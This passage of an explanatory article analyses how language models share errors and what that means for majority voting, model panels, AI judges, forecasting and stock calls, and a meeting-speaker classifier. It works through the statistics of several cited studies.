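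But models rarely choose all wrong options equally often. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 75% of all wrong answers and the others 12.5% each. Two models that err independently would then give the same wrong answer on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the questions they both get wrong, almost exactly the 60% figure for HELM. That figure therefore doesn't show that particular models resemble each other. Shared errors harm a vote equally whether they come from similar models or from a popular wrong option, but the cause matters when choosing a panel. Replacing a member can help if two models share a quirk, but not if every model picks the same wrong option.

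In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) set the baseline separately for each question. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to that question coincide. They then tested whether a model's writing predicts which other models it will share errors with. They collected replies to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of replies together, since two texts with a similar structure compress into a smaller file. They subtracted the result expected from shuffled versions of the same texts.

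Pairs of models whose replies differed more in this way shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the relationship was weak (a mean rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and meaning). Five-model panels chosen for these differences returned a wrong majority answer on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for panels whose members were just as accurate, and were right on 72.4% instead of 71.6%. Some models therefore resemble each other in ways that affect a vote, and one can detect this without an answer key, but choosing panels this way raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

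### Developer, family and capability

Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models err alike. With other factors held constant, having the same developer raised agreement on joint errors by 6.6 points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on joint errors more often than two average models, by 13.5 points on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face.

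Models sold under different company names may be the same model. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Three later studies compared error correlations within and between model families. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested recent models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covered 17 models that answer questions about images. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. Its figures come from probes, simple classifiers that extract a verdict from a model's internal activations instead of its text.

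| Study | Correlation within a family | Correlation between families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mix of easier benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Mixing families lowered the correlation every time, but not by much. Gorbett and colleagues show why such a reduction may hardly matter to an overseer. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

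p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that rate to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering one model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 8.1%. In the actual data, pairing models from different families lowered the rate from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other.

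Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked more closely at capability, using a measure called CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would. It uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar. Suppose two models each give the right one of four options an average probability of 0.8. Independent models would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 0.653. If these two agree with probability 0.8, their CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. CAPA is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical, fully confident ones.

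Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Models with an alternative architecture didn't appear different enough to reverse the trend.

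Faulty answer keys could still contribute to the shared errors. If a key is wrong on 2% of questions and capable models answer those questions correctly, they will all be marked wrong for the same reply. Such questions make up 5% of the recorded errors of a model that scores 60%, but 40% of the errors of one that scores 95%. Goel and colleagues chose benchmarks on which the leading models still made many mistakes, which limits this effect. The effect will be larger for newer models on the same tests.

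*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) is a counterexample to the trend. It gave models a deviation score on each of 62 tasks. The scores of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while the weaker models' scores had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. With only 62 tasks, the true correlation between the best two could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36, but even 0.36 is low.

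### Judges that share the errors they should catch

A model acting as a judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and found that these judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same developer. The judges underrated more accurate models because they marked down correct answers to questions they would have got wrong themselves.

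Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions. The judges did not see the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Setting voting weights by an AI judge's scores would therefore give too much weight to models that repeat the judge's mistakes.

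Shared errors also affect systems that need only one approval. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the difference may not all be error. In a related hiring simulation, firms did best with the latest models from each company. These models were more correlated than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

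### Questions that every model gets wrong

Voting can't produce a correct answer that none of the models gave. Chen ran 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, on 330 problems from MATH-500, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A Gaussian model with one shared factor, like the one described earlier, predicts only 2.1% from the correlations between pairs of models. Pairwise correlations don't determine how many problems all the models fail, and Chen found that the prediction became less accurate as the pool of models grew.

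Some of these joint failures may be grading errors. Chen's best single model scored 83.6%, and picking a correct answer whenever any of the 67 models gave one would have scored 94.8%. In *LLMs as a Jury*, four models scored 96.6% by voting on the full set of questions, from which Chen's are drawn. Chen's subset could be harder, but a grading program that rejects correct answers in an unexpected form would also produce joint failures. An earlier version of Chen's grading program scored one model 26 points too low.

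Question format also affects how often all models fail together. On each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, at least one of 52 models was right. Chen then removed the options from 79 of the questions and had five AI judges mark the free-text answers. On 10 of the 79, every model was wrong. The options make joint failure rare partly because some model will guess correctly. If fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* is therefore weak evidence that the models collectively knew the answers, as the paper concludes.

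Even small panels of models make unanimous errors often enough to matter. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models all contradicted the reference database on 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no items about writing systems, or 5.7%. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models got wrong. If the models had picked among the wrong options at random, the most popular one would have received about 23% of their answers. Across the 160 questions, its actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. The questions near 100% are worth checking for mistakes in the answer key.

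Chen also compared every possible panel of three from 15 models with the panel's best member. A majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate on MMLU-Pro and 2 points less accurate on the easier mix, because weaker members outvoted stronger ones. But when the members were similarly accurate, three different models beat three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro. The error correlation was 0.42 between the models and 0.80 between the samples.

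### Forecasts and stock calls

Forecasting questions avoid faulty answer keys, but they have another source of shared error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, much of this correlation would exist even between unrelated forecasters, because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction. For example, if an event is equally likely to happen or not, and two forecasts vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. The comparison with people is therefore informative only if both figures use similar questions and the same measure.

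Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks from February to November 2026. A Buy was right if the price rose over about the next month, and a Sell was right if it fell. All three models made a call in 177 cases with a known outcome. In those cases, the models were right 60.1% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time. A majority of three independent voters with the same average accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes.

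The models almost always voted Buy. In the 161 cases for which Zhang gives the pattern of votes, all three models voted Buy in 155 and Sell in three. The other three cases were split, so positive weights could have changed at most three decisions.

The five-point shortfall is not a realistic estimate of what a better panel could gain. The models could err independently only if each had its own information about future prices, and even then, news that arrives after the calls would make all three wrong together. The sample also exaggerates how often the models agree. Zhang doesn't count Hold as a call, which excludes days when one model outputs Buy and another outputs Hold. DeepSeek made 746 calls, more than a quarter of them Sells, but all three models made a call on the same stock and day only 189 times. The cases also overlap in time and mostly involve technology companies, so they amount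 to far fewer than 177 separate tests.

Zhang's own trading policy buys on a signal that combines all three models, but sells when DeepSeek's output is Sell, regardless of the other two. The stock fell after 58.5% of the 53 sales with a known outcome, compared with 51.4% for random stocks on the same dates. This difference could easily be due to chance.

### Three versions of one classifier

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2026) uses a majority vote to process recordings of 1,565 public meetings in five US cities. The system classifies each speaker from the audio as an official or a member of the public. All three voters are the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different inputs. The first receives five labelled examples before each clip. The second receives audio of people who spoke at about the same time in the meeting, with labels from its own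 earlier passes. The third receives audio of three consecutive speakers and classifies the middle one.

On 1,761 speakers whom people had also labelled, the three versions scored 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%, and their majority vote scored 87.7%. A majority vote of three independent voters with the same accuracies would have scored 94.3%. The versions' majority beat the best version by only one point, which could be chance (p = 0.097). The versions' agreement rates imply an error correlation of about 0.5 between each pair, which makes their three votes equivalent to roughly 1.5 independent votes.

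Weighting the versions by accuracy would have changed nothing, because their log-odds weights are so similar that any two outweigh the third. Changing the threshold had a clear effect. With a majority vote, 89.5% of the speakers labelled as members of the public were labelled correctly, and the system found 77.7% of all such speakers. When the first and third versions both had to choose that label, 93.0% of the labels were correct, but the system found only 65.2% of these speakers. When the label from either the second or the third version was enough, only 80.3% of the labels were correct, but the system found 85.4% of these speakers.

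The human labels are majority votes among three annotators, and errors in them could look like shared errors by the model. If 12% of the labels were wrong and the three versions otherwise erred independently, their majority would score about 87.8%, almost exactly the observed figure. The annotators' rate of agreement suggests that only about 1.4% of the labels are wrong if the annotators err independently. But they heard the same unclear recordings, so they may share mistakes. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the expected score would still be 92.2%, so label errors would have to be common to explain most of the shortfall.

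This analysis is possible because Liu and colleagues report each version's accuracy as well as the result of the vote. A final score alone doesn't show whether a good result came from the voting rule or the model. When a company samples many answers in parallel for a product, or a team does so in a competition, others can judge the voting rule only if similar details are published, including the accuracy of one sample, the number of samples, how the system combined them, and whether a verifier supplied scores.

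### Why the causes are hard to separate

Two models can fail on the same question because it is hard, because the answer key is wrong, or because both learned the same misconception from similar training data. All three raise the measured correlation between their errors, but the remedies differ. A wrong key needs correcting, and a model trained on different data may avoid the shared misconception. If a question is hard because it lacks the information needed to answer it, neither more models nor better weights will help.

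Gorbett and colleagues found a way to identify some shared errors without relying on the answer key. They asked models separately about each claim in a pair of opposites, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this must have made the same mistake. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this test identified between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their text answers. In the remaining cases, at least one of the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the test can't distinguish from a correct verdict.

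The test shows that an error is real but not why the models share it. Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that confident errors recur across providers more often than a chance baseline predicts, but if the baseline doesn't account for how hard each question is, this doesn't show why the models share the errors either. Goel and colleagues say that showing what similarity causes would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

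The results also depend on which systems are in the data. Public leaderboards can include many models adapted from the same base, so the average pair may be more alike than the members of a carefully chosen panel. Zhang evaluated the trading rules on the same record used to develop them. Liu and colleagues also chose their voting rule and reported its accuracy on the same speakers, but a check on a separate half of the meetings gave almost the same score, 87.4%.
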